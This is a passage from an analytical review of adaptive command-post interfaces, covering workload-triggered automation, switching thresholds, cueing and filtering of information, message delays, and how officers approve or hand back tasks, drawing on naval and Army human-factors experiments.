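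The runs without adaptation showed a problem with relying on people's own sense of their workload. The scenarios involving smugglers and a possible terrorist attack contained more ambiguous tracks than the conventional warfare scenarios. The crews replied more slowly in them and left more tracks waiting, yet rated their workload no higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think the crews kept their effort comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something further out. One participant admitted that he should have rated his workload at the top of the scale for much of the time, because he hadn't finished the work, so he would have received no help from an interface that adapted only to ratings.

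Warfare officers left more signals unanswered than their assistants did, mainly in the harder scenarios. Assistants learn to build a complete picture, while warfare officers concentrate on possible threats and normally leave the easy cases to an assistant. An interface that uses a threshold suited to assistants could therefore misclassify a commander's deliberate neglect of minor matters as overload. The warfare officers were lieutenant commanders, so their results apply more directly to command staff than students' results do.

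The efficiency gain is weaker evidence about the trigger. As in the DARPA trials, the comparison was with no help, so the gain may have come more from the automation itself than from its timing. The trigger also relied mainly on performance and less on the load model, so the trial was a weak test of combining the two.

### Is it the timing that helps?

Experimenters can test whether the timing of help matters by giving some people the same help at random moments. Wilson and Russell did this in *Performance enhancement in an uninhabited air vehicle task using psychophysiologically determined adaptive aiding* (2007). Participants operated simulated drones while a neural network classified their workload as high or low from physiological signals. They performed better with help timed by these classifications than with no help or randomly timed help. The help also worked better when the researchers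 set each person's difficulty threshold for help individually instead of using a group average.

This is good evidence that timing matters, at least in a drone simulation, but it doesn't show that the timing has to be based on body measurements. The researchers controlled the task's difficulty, so a simple measure of difficulty might have identified many of the same moments to help. A command post considering body sensors needs a comparison with that simpler measure more than one with randomly timed help.

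Later research gives mixed support. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a cockpit guidance system with novice and expert pilots, comparing adaptive guidance with a checklist and randomly changing guidance. Adaptive guidance kept pilots' memory load in the best range more often than either alternative, but random guidance did better for perceptual load. Pilots finished somewhat faster with adaptive guidance, though the difference was not statistically significant. The main results are software estimates of pilots' load, so they don't establish that adaptive guidance improved flying.

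Teo and colleagues compared adaptive help with help given regardless of workload. In a simulated patrol, participants playing soldiers watched a map for changes and, in some periods, a robot's video for threats. Once a participant's workload index crossed a threshold, the system marked each map change with a beep. Participants who had not crossed the threshold after ten minutes got the beeps anyway. Performance improved more in the adaptive group, but the groups differed from the start because the adaptive group contained the people who showed physiological signs of high workload. They may have had more to gain from any help.

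Other studies leave the question open. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, which reports a test in realistic air traffic control, also describes two early experiments in which EEG switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Workload fell when the automation came on, but it probably would have fallen regardless of the timing. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) recommends that future research include sham adaptation, in which the difficulty only appears to follow the trainee's brain signals, because trainees' expectations could affect the results. No one appears to have repeated Wilson and Russell's experiment using commanders or their staff as participants.

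### Why a single threshold makes the interface flip

An adaptive interface changes the workload it measures, which can make it switch repeatedly between helping and not helping. Suppose it starts helping when an officer's workload reading rises above 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and stops when the reading falls below 70. At a reading of 76, the interface starts holding back minor messages. This lowers the reading to 64, so the interface releases them. The reading then returns to 76, and the cycle repeats.

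Frequent changes are harmful in themselves. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) describes three experiments at the US Naval Postgraduate School, each with 40 people doing several tasks at once. When one task switched between manual and automatic control, signs of higher workload lasted for up to 30 seconds, so an interface that switched every minute could keep its operator in this state for half the time. In the last experiment, 15 of the 40 participants did not immediately notice that automatic control was on, despite extra training and six separate cues.

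The usual remedy is to set separate thresholds for starting and ending the help, known as hysteresis, and to require the reading to stay past each one for a minimum time. For example, help could start after the reading has been above 70 for 20 seconds and end after it has been below 55 for 60 seconds. These numbers are invented, as is the sequence in the table, in which help lowers the reading by 12 points.

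| Time (min:sec) | Load reading | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:10 | 74 for 12 seconds, then 62 | No change, because the peak is too short |
| 1:00 | Rises to 76 and stays there | The 20-second count begins |
| 1:20 | Falls to 64 as the help takes effect | Help starts, and continues because 64 is above 55 |
| 4:00 | Falls to 52 | The 60-second count begins |
| 4:40 | Rises to 57 | The count stops after 40 seconds, and help continues |
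| 6:00 | Falls to 50 and stays there | A new 60-second count begins |
| 7:00 | Returns to 62 without the help | Help ends, and stays off because 62 is below 70 |

An interface that is quicker to start help than to end it suits a busy officer, since ending help too early returns work to someone who may still need the relief. But the gap between the two thresholds must be at least as large as the relief, or help can switch on and off repeatedly under a steady load. Let L be the load without help and R the number of points help takes off it. Help starts when L is above 70 and ends when L − R is below 55, which means L is below 55 + R. If R is 15 or less, no steady load can meet both conditions.

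If R is 20, a steady load of 72 meets both. Help lowers the reading to 52 and ends after 60 seconds. The reading then returns to 72, and help starts again 20 seconds later. The interface would change twice every 80 seconds, so the holding times would slow the flipping but not stop it. The software could avoid this by counting held messages and automated tasks as load when it checks whether to end the help. This is easy with a task count but much harder with a heart sensor, which can measure only how the officer responds to the work that remains.

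Rowan's result suggests another safeguard. If ending the help briefly raises the officer's workload, the interface could treat this as a new overload and start helping again. To prevent this, the interface could ignore workload readings for the first 30 seconds after each change.

Critical events need to bypass all these delays. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres while the software waits 20 seconds to confirm that an officer is overloaded. This is a good reason to keep a separate safety net, as de Greef and Arciszewski do.

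### Weighing a wrong change against a missed one

The thresholds in the example are arbitrary, but a designer can derive a better rule from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the operator is overloaded. C_false is the cost of changing the interface when the operator is coping, and C_missed is the cost of leaving it alone when the operator is overloaded. If correct choices cost nothing, the expected costs are:

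- Changing: (1 − p) × C_false
- Not changing: p × C_missed

Changing is worthwhile when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

C_false < p × (C_false + C_missed)

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

Suppose that missing an overload does 4 units of harm. Holding back routine messages unnecessarily might do 1 unit, so it would be worthwhile when the probability of overload is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Taking over the identification of aircraft unnecessarily might do 6 units, because the officer could lose track of them, so it would be worthwhile only above 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 60 percent. In the eight-hour watch worked through earlier, about 49 percent of the better detector's alarms were right, so one of its alarms would justify holding the messages but not taking over identification.

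Even a correct change carries a penalty if the transition adds work. If that penalty is S for every change, the threshold becomes (C_false + S) / (C_false + C_missed). With S at 1 unit, the threshold for holding messages doubles to 40 percent. The weaker detector in the same example, whose alarms were right about one time in four, would then no longer justify even holding messages.

The formula needs a calibrated probability, but a load reading of 70 doesn't mean a 70 percent chance of overload. Designers would also have to put numbers on the possible harms, which is partly a military judgement. Holding back a message may do no harm on a quiet patrol but a great deal during an attack, when a routine report from a neighbouring unit might explain an unknown aircraft.

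The harm done by each error can also change as errors accumulate. Zhou and Liao explain that designers of hazard alarms usually set low thresholds because a missed hazard can kill someone. If a command display followed the same policy, officers might learn to undo its changes without looking, just as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. C_false would then be higher for the hundredth wrong change than for the first, and a threshold that looked sensible in a short trial would be too low for a long deployment.

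## What the interface changes under load

Once a trigger fires, the interface can do anything from flashing a symbol to taking over part of the officer's job. Stronger changes usually save the officer more effort, but mistakes the interface makes may be harder to notice and undo. The table lists the changes from mildest to strongest.

| Change | Load it relieves | New error it invites |
| --- | --- | --- |
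| Cue a missed event | Scanning the screens for changes | The officer follows the cues and misses an event that has none |
| Regroup or filter information | Searching a cluttered map | The filter hides the one aircraft that mattered |
| Delay an interruption | Switching between tasks | A held message arrives too late to use |
| Move a message to sound or touch | Reading while the eyes are busy | The officer misreads a vibration or misses a sound in a noisy room |
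| Summarise | Reading and combining many reports | The summary leaves out the exception |
| Take over a task | Doing the task | The software makes a mistake, and the officer no longer follows the task closely enough to catch it |

### Cueing a missed event

A cue directs the officer's eyes but leaves all the information in place. People need this help more than they think. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports laboratory versions of naval air defence in which participants missed 30 percent of significant changes while watching the display and up to 48 percent of those that happened during an interruption of 30 or 120 seconds. Simple pop-up alerts did little to help.

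*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), a Texas A&M University study, tested cues that appeared only when a person had missed something. The participants were 25 students with an average age of 22, most of whom had military training. Each played a mission commander who had to get a political convoy through hostile territory. Three simulated operators flew drones that searched for missiles, and the student could reassign the drones, hold or reroute the convoy, and call on a surveillance aircraft. The information appeared on three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display.

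An eye tracker at the main map recorded where the student looked. The display added a warning message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the student did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important change, such as the loss of a drone.

Each student completed one trial with the cues and one without, and the researchers varied which came first. Twice in each trial they called the student away to do another task, then timed the first decision after the student returned. They scored each trial out of 100:

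- Convoy health at the end: 50 percent
- Time to complete the mission: 35 percent
- Late strikes reported: 15 percent

Students scored higher with the cues (p = .013), but the benefit depended on the order of the trials (p = .035). Students who started without cues did much better in their second, cued trial (p < .001), while those who started with cues did about equally well in both (p = .770).

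Practice could produce this pattern. Suppose the cues raise scores by 5 points, and practice adds 5 points to whichever trial comes second. When the cued trial comes second, it gets both gains and scores 10 points higher than the uncued trial. When it comes first, each trial gets one 5-point gain, so the scores are equal. The average advantage across the two orders is 5 points, which is the true effect of the cues.

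The overall result is therefore still evidence that the cues helped, provided students gained equally from practice in both orders. But students who began without cues had to learn to scan the screens for themselves, and they may have learned more that way. If so, the average would include some of that learning in the cues' apparent benefit. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues recommend giving the cues to only one of two groups, which would remove the problem.

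The cues did not significantly speed up decisions after an interruption. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, but individual times varied widely. For simple decisions, it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. Students spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar in the cued trial, about 13 seconds instead of 19, perhaps because a healthier convoy needed less checking. This is weak evidence, since the researchers made 16 comparisons of gaze and pupil size, and about one comparison in 20 would be significant by chance.

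In interviews, 88 percent of the students said they hadn't noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues welcome this because conspicuous alerts have annoyed people in other studies. The students may have read the messages without recognising them as cues, as nobody had told them which trial included them. A few did remember the cues, and one said that a message about a lost drone had prompted them to look for a replacement.

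If cues can steer officers who don't notice them, however, those officers can't question whether the software is right, as they could if they knew why a box was blinking. They also might not notice if the cues stopped working or if an enemy used decoys to trigger them. Officers couldn't reliably say whether a cue had influenced them, so the software should log every cue for staff to examine afterwards.

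The experiment is a reasonable first test, but its participants were students in a simulator, and its composite score is not a validated measure of human performance. The cues also appeared only on the main map, so a commander looking at another screen could miss them.

### Regrouping and filtering information

Filtering goes further than a cue because it makes some information harder to see. St. John and Smallman describe an air-defence display that rated each aircraft's threat using fairly simple rules and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones. Users could find the dangerous aircraft without searching the whole map, and their performance improved substantially.

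Selective highlighting can have a similar effect without fading anything. Frame and colleagues, cited by Jei and colleagues, compared two aids for finding important details in military intelligence scenes. One highlighted every person and vehicle. The other highlighted fewer items but chose the most relevant, including easily overlooked weapons and gas canisters. People using the second aid identified the essential details better.

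Both methods depend on the software correctly identifying what matters, and small error rates add up. Suppose a filter fades 30 aircraft on a screen, and each has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one faded aircraft is dangerous is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

Fading an aircraft's symbol is safer than deleting it, because the officer can still find it. The software could also restore a faded symbol to full brightness whenever the aircraft turns towards the ship, speeds up or switches on a fire-control radar. St. John and Smallman list these changes as possible signs of a new threat.

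Regrouping carries a different risk. After an interruption, an officer has to match the symbols on the screen to the ones they remember. If the software has also moved the symbols, the officer must separate changes in the battle from changes in the display. Regrouping suits a list of aircraft better than a map, where a symbol's position represents a real location.

### Delaying interruptions

Officers do not always put urgent work ahead of messages, even when they know they should. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, had 42 Navy participants monitor and redirect simulated Tomahawk missiles while questions arrived in a chat window. Participants were told repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last. Many still answered all their messages before turning to an urgent missile.

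Cummings classed people as fixated on chat if they were still answering messages ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. Fixated people tended to perform worse overall, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and she had not planned the analysis in advance. People who were already struggling with the missiles may have turned to chat because it was easier.

Holding messages back would remove the temptation. The DARPA prototype for Tomahawk coordinators held back non-critical alerts. Cummings suggests that the best time to interrupt is when the operator is between tasks or only monitoring. Interruptions are most disruptive while a person is planning an action or evaluating its result. In a fast battle, though, a pause may not come for a long time.

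Holding messages back is risky because software can't always tell which ones matter. A routine report, for example, might explain an unknown aircraft. Cummings cites a finding by Czerwinski and colleagues that messages relevant to the current task disrupted people less than irrelevant ones. An interface could let relevant messages through, but it would have to track what the officer was working on. It should at least show how many messages it is holding and who sent them, and release each one before it becomes useless.

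### Moving a message to sound or touch

An officer whose eyes are busy may still be able to listen or feel a vibration. Sound also reaches people who are facing the wrong way, which would address a weakness of the Texas A&M cues. Jei and colleagues have begun a study that adds sound.

In two experiments in aviation and defence, a vibrating vest or belt directed people's attention and improved their performance. But in other studies, people misjudged where on the body a vibration was or what it meant. A buzz on the left side, for example, could be taken for a threat to the left of the ship or a message from the unit on the left flank. A command post would therefore be wise to give vibration one simple meaning, such as "look at the main map".

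Sound competes with radios and conversation, and an officer who misses a spoken warning can't glance back at it. The interface should therefore keep a written copy on the screen, so moving a message to another sense reduces screen clutter less than it first appears to.

### Summarising

Summaries save officers from combining many readings themselves. *Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming* (Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell, 2022) describes displays for instructors and mission commanders who oversee naval flight officers and fighter pilots in an air battle. During the mission, the displays show broad scores, such as performance, risk and workload, because a busy commander has no spare capacity to study charts. Users can open the detail behind a score, mainly for the debriefing.

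A team's average workload can hide one person's overload. The design uses heart recordings to rate each person's workload from 1 to 10, with 4 to 6 as the best range and 7 or more as overload. If three pilots are at 4 and a fourth is at 10, the average is 5.5, which is within the best range. Dideriksen and colleagues include the spread of workload in one of their scores, which should make such a case easier to notice. Showing the worst individual reading beside the average would be simpler and easier to interpret.

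Written summaries can also omit important information. Software that condenses 40 reports into a paragraph may describe the 39 routine ones accurately and leave out the one about a blocked bridge. An officer can check each sentence if it links to its original report, but the links don't show which reports were left out.

### Taking over a task

The interface reduces workload most by doing part of the officer's work. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports two experiments that tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 16 paid young adults. The participants supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets found by the drone, helped the robot past obstacles, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever a unit's symbol moved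 on the map.

The first experiment had no automation. Participants noticed 35 percent of the symbol movements that happened while they were working on the drone task, but only 13 percent of those that coincided with a flashing request from the robot.

The second experiment compared three conditions. In one, participants did everything themselves. In the fixed condition, target-recognition software took over identifying targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four symbol movements. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the mission.

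| Measure | No automation | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive and fixed automation both did clearly better than no automation. Adaptive automation also did better than fixed automation on symbol movements and workload, but the difference in awareness was not statistically significant.

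The adaptive rule probably did not cause this further gain, because it hardly changed what participants received. They completed 64 missions in the adaptive condition, and the software took over in 60 of them, at the same halfway point as in the fixed condition. When Parasuraman and colleagues excluded the participants who had sometimes gone without the software, the results were the same. The remaining participants got the same help at the same time in both conditions, so something else must have caused the difference, possibly chance.

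The experiment suggests that relieving people of one task frees their attention for others, but it doesn't show how well they would have caught the software's mistakes. A commander who no longer identifies targets may notice more movement on the map but be less able to tell when a symbol is wrong.

An experiment by Hilburn and colleagues with military air traffic controllers gives stronger support for adaptation, because its conditions did differ. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* reports that the controllers used software that worked out the best descent paths for aircraft. Pupil and heart measurements indicated that the software reduced workload more when it came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or came on only in light traffic. The only trigger was the amount of traffic.

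### TADMUS: redesigning the display around decisions

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme to improve officers' decisions, mainly through training and better displays, with little adaptation. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who direct its air defence together.

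The designers started from how such officers make decisions. An analysis of their work found that 87 percent of the information exchanges used to assess a situation involved matching events to a familiar pattern. In another 12 percent, officers built a story to explain what they saw. Under pressure, they confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and held on to their first judgement after new evidence arrived.

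The display's panels addressed these problems. One plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so that officers didn't have to remember its path, and showed whether the aircraft and the ship were within range of each other's weapons. Another listed the planned responses and when to carry them out. A third gave the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, and the assumptions behind it. The designers chose not to filter the data. In the later version, the panels sat side by side so that none covered another, and the main element that changed was a row of buttons, which put the most urgent aircraft first.

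Eight expert Navy teams tried an earlier version in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, the teams identified more critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not near the end, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They also took more of the required defensive actions in time and spent less time passing sensor data to each other by voice.

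These participants were much closer to real commanders than the students in the other experiments. But the trial was small and couldn't show which panels produced the benefit. It also used older displays that served officers poorly in demanding missions as its baseline, so the comparison shows how much room there was for improvement before anyone tried to measure workload.

Testing also exposed mistakes that the designers could fix once for everyone. They dropped a panel that compared aircraft with known threats because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. The officers asked to customise the display and override its priorities and threat assessments. These changes would make the display more adaptable by its users but would not make it adapt more on its own.

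### Does a stable display work better?

People who use the same layout every day learn to look in the right place without thinking. Bennett warns that a changing interface can prevent such habits from forming. Surprise changes, which Charles Billings and David Woods warned of in 1994, also force an officer under pressure to work out what the display is showing while trying to understand the battle.

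A change in the interface can also keep an officer from noticing events in the battle. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment by Durlach in which people noticed 79 percent of the changes in symbols' positions on a command map, but only 37 percent when a window closed at the same time. An interface that closes windows to help an overloaded officer could make the officer miss an enemy advance.

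The evidence for changing displays is weaker. In 1985, Greenberg and Witten found that a telephone directory with an adaptive menu worked better than one with a fixed menu, but looking up a number is far simpler than command work. In Bennett's flying study, the improved fixed display helped pilots follow the route but was worse than the old one for timing. No fixed display was best at everything, so switching between them was worth trying, but the adaptive version did not significantly outperform the improved fixed display.

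None of these experiments compared an adaptive display with a well-designed fixed one in tests with commanders. Until one does, improving the fixed display first is probably the better choice, because its benefits don't depend on correctly estimating the officer's workload. Designers can then add changes that keep the layout the same, such as highlighting or dimming symbols in place, or holding messages in a fixed tray. Larger changes could wait until the officer asks for them.

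## Who approves a transfer of work to automation

An officer can order the software to take over a task or approve its proposal to do so. The software can also take over unless the officer objects, or take over and notify the officer afterwards. These arrangements differ in how much attention they require from the officer and how much control the officer keeps. Each also needs a way to return the task to the officer.

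### Four arrangements

Researchers often describe the choice with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Cummings and Mitchell reproduce it in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it ignores the human. At level 5, often called management by consent, it acts only if the human approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

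| Arrangement | What it costs in attention | Control the operator keeps | How the task usually comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator initiates | Noticing the need for help and ordering it, often at the busiest moment | Full | The operator takes it back when ready |
| The system proposes and the operator consents | Judging every proposal | Full, unless the operator approves without looking | The system suggests the return and the operator accepts |
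| The system acts unless vetoed | Watching for proposals and answering the bad ones in time | Lost whenever the operator misses the deadline | It returns by default, perhaps unnoticed |
| The system acts and reports | Reading the report and adjusting to the change | Correction afterwards, if that is still possible | The system returns it, with or without warning |

Consent and veto differ most when the operator does not answer, because the automation then takes no action under a consent rule but proceeds under a veto rule. An interrupted officer can easily miss a proposal, as people missed changes in the naval air-defence experiments. A 30-second veto period could pass during one telephone call.

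A veto also saves less attention than it appears to. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) models how many drones one person can supervise when the drones sometimes have to wait for attention. Even with a veto arrangement, which should shorten the wait, delays from lost situation awareness cut the predicted number by 36 percent.

Experiments slightly favour requiring the operator's consent. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites a study by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlling several simulated vehicles did better when the automation needed their consent than when it acted unless they vetoed it, or when they controlled the vehicles manually. Cummings and Mitchell report that a later study by the same group found no difference.

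Operators may prefer to start the transfer themselves. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites research in which people felt more in control when they chose to delegate and could resist delegation that the system started. But an overloaded officer may not ask for help, because people can fall behind without feeling busier, as the Dutch naval crews did.

### Handing the task back

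Taking a task back from automation can be harder than handing it over. If software has been identifying aircraft for ten minutes, the officer who takes over has to learn which aircraft have arrived, which identifications are doubtful and what the software was about to do. Porat and colleagues note that switching between tasks can also disorient people and make their responses slower and less accurate.

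*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving simulator in which people had to abandon a memory task and take over the driving at once when they were seven seconds from a collision. Seven seconds may be enough to start steering, but an officer who spent only two seconds on each of 30 aircraft would need a minute to review them.

A command interface can often avoid such a deadline because the software can keep working until the officer is ready. It could announce that it is handing back the work, list what it has done and what remains unfinished, and stop only when the officer accepts. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that AI agents keep a similar record of their responsibilities and outstanding commitments. The record is most useful when the software fails and can't keep working while the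 officer catches up.

### The Army aviator experiment

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared voluntary and forced handoffs in an experiment with 24 qualified Army aviators (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*). The 23 men and one woman averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each pilot did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks.

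Vogl and colleagues used IMPRINT, a task model that estimates workload from how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other, to determine when the adaptive system should help. They did not use physiological sensors for this because they consider it infeasible with current technology. They scored all 192 combinations of subtasks in advance. During a session, the software looked up the load over the past ten seconds and used the scenario script to predict the load over the next five.

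When the score rose above an upper threshold, the software chose the task whose automation would relieve the pilot most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the software chose a task to return to the pilot. The automation was set to score about 80 percent on each task, or 85 percent on tracking, which is similar to a novice's score or slightly better.

Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, one for every combination of two features:

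- **Handoff.** In voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. In forced sessions, the software made both changes itself and the pilot could not reverse them.
- **Display.** The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the pilot partly adjust how the software made its choices. The opaque display showed only the switches.

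Vogl and colleagues assessed workload by combining ratings, bodily signals and task scores. To assess awareness, they combined ratings and eye movements with answers to questions asked while the simulation was frozen. They assessed trust with a questionnaire, pilots' use of automation and the time pilots spent watching automated tasks. The table gives the results for each combined set of measures. The effect size, η², runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of variation in the scores that a feature explains, after allowing for differences between pilots.

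| Outcome | Display | Handoff | Interaction of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload | η² = .35, p = .002 | η² = .07, p = .205 | η² = .29, p = .006 |
| Situation awareness | η² = .29, p = .005 | η² = .58, p < .001 | η² = .24, p = .012 |
| Trust | η² = .11, p = .098 | η² = .34, p = .002 | η² = .10, p = .131 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload, that voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension and improved trust, and that the opaque display with voluntary handoffs did best overall. They recommend this combination as the default in Army aircraft, with fuller explanations during training or on request.

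The averages for individual measures support the conclusion about comprehension but conflict with the conclusion about displays. Higher scores are better in the first six rows of the next table.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
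| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (foreseeing what comes next) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Multitasking efficiency (partial η² = .92) and the warning-light score (partial η² = .46) were the only workload measures that differed significantly between the displays. Average scores on both were better with the transparent display. Projection was also better with the transparent display, although Vogl and colleagues write that the opaque display improved it. They had reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and a misreading of those signs could explain the conflict over workload. It could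 not explain the conflict over projection, because they did not reverse the projection scores.

Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is poor evidence for hiding the automation's reasoning. Pilots' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between displays, and on the averages alone, the transparent, voluntary sessions look at least as good as the opaque, voluntary ones. In other research, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately (*Adaptable Automation Transparency*).

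The advantage of voluntary handoffs is much clearer for comprehension (partial η² = .63), but one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and pilots who had worked the switches themselves would remember. Perception, or knowledge of the display's current state, was slightly worse with voluntary handoffs (partial η² = .27), perhaps because considering each suggestion took some of the pilots' attention away from the lights and gauges.

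The trust result comes from behaviour, since answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Pilots spent less time watching the automated fuel task in voluntary sessions (partial η² = .28), the only individual trust measure that differed significantly. Watching less is a sign of reliance, but not necessarily of calibrated trust. The automation performed only about as well as a novice, so some pilots may have watched it too little. Its reliability stayed constant, so the experiment couldn't show whether pilots would adjust their trust if the reliability changed.

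### How far the result carries to command

The pilots worked alone for ten minutes at a time on a low-fidelity cockpit simulation, where a light or a fuel level has a correct setting. A commander's tasks are often less clear and often shared with a staff. Consent also took the pilots little effort, since they had only to look at a coloured switch and decide. A proposal to move three reconnaissance drones needs more thought. If an officer received 20 such proposals an hour and spent 30 seconds on each, approvals would take ten minutes of every hour.

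The trigger also used unusually good information because the software had the script. In a real command post, the software would sometimes propose help at the wrong moment, and an officer whose consent was required could refuse. Voluntary handoffs would therefore be more valuable there, as long as bad proposals were rare enough that officers still considered each one.

Pilots in the forced condition could not take a task back, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with a system that acted first and let them reverse the change, or one that gave them time to veto it. The transparent condition tested a single panel about workload, which is quite different from a display of the evidence that a vehicle is hostile.

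The finding about comprehension probably generalizes best. An officer who approves a transfer knows that the software has the task. Without that knowledge, two people could duplicate the work, or the officer could assume that the software was monitoring an aircraft when nobody was.

### Agreeing the limits in advance

Asking for consent during overload adds a decision when the officer has the least time to make one. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose a form of delegation that can move much of this decision to an earlier, calmer moment. They base it on a sports team's playbook. When a captain calls a play by name, the players know the goal and the general plan, and they work out the details themselves. Software can do the same if it and the operator share a model of how large tasks break down into smaller ones.

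Christopher Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype of this system, called Playbook, for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. An operator could choose the play "Airfield Denial" and specify a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software then filled in the rest, or reported that it could not, for example because the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range. Operators could plan a mission for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or open any step and give more detailed orders.

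Miller lists five ways to delegate. Applied to message sorting in a command post, they might look like this:

- **A goal:** keep the commander's inbox below ten unread messages.
- **A plan:** group duplicates first, then file routine supply reports.
- **A prohibition:** never hold a message from a unit in contact with the enemy.
- **A requirement:** show the number of held messages at all times.
- **A policy:** rank reports about the river crossing above reports about the airfield.

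With these limits in place, a workload trigger could start the play automatically, since the officer would have approved the help in advance and left only the timing to the software. But the situation may change after the officer sets the limits. A rule set at dawn to handle supply reports as routine could be dangerous by noon if ammunition is running out. Plays should therefore expire after a set time or when the mission changes.

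Armies already delegate to people in a similar way. A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. It lets subordinates adapt when the plan fails, without waiting for new orders. Miller built a policy system on this idea to allocate scarce network capacity. A commander might rate the importance of requests for weather information at 0.2 in general, but at 0.8 when a reconnaissance task needs the information from a particular satellite.

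The system also combines policies up the chain of command. In one of Miller's examples, a commander values a request at 0.9. The next superior values it at 0.5 and chooses to override the subordinate. The commander above them values it at 0.7 and chooses to average that with the 0.5, so the final importance is (0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

The comparison with commander's intent is weaker where orders depend on unstated assumptions. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that a football captain doesn't need to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Software lacks this common sense unless designers supply it, so it should ask for confirmation before following an order that breaks an ordinary expectation, such as a play that would leave a drone short of fuel. But Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that full awareness of what the automation is doing would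 cancel the saving in workload, and that the delegated instructions should determine what the system reports. An officer who ordered a route would then be told about departures from it, but not about every turn.

Evidence that plays help is still limited. *Delegation Architectures* describes prototypes that Miller had not yet tested rigorously with operators, and it warns that delegating to automation, like delegating to a poorly trained subordinate, can cause more work than it saves. Porat and colleagues cite a later study by Calhoun and colleagues in which pilots could move between four levels of control, from manual flying to plays. The results were promising, but the pilots wanted to mix levels within a single task.

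### When the system should act without asking

A system can't depend on the operator's consent when the operator is unable to give it. Vogl and colleagues accept forced takeovers when a pilot is incapacitated or an aircraft is about to crash, as long as the system clearly justifies the takeover and gives the pilot a quick way to resume control.

In a command post, unlike in a lone pilot's cockpit, another person can take over. If a commander stops responding, the software should first ask for a simple acknowledgement, since the commander may just be on the telephone, and then alert the deputy. It would need to act alone only on tasks that could not wait for either of them. A colleague may also be a better choice than automation when the commander is responsive but overloaded. Porat and colleagues found that teams of experienced drone operators generally outperformed one operator controlling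 the same number of drones, except when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped.

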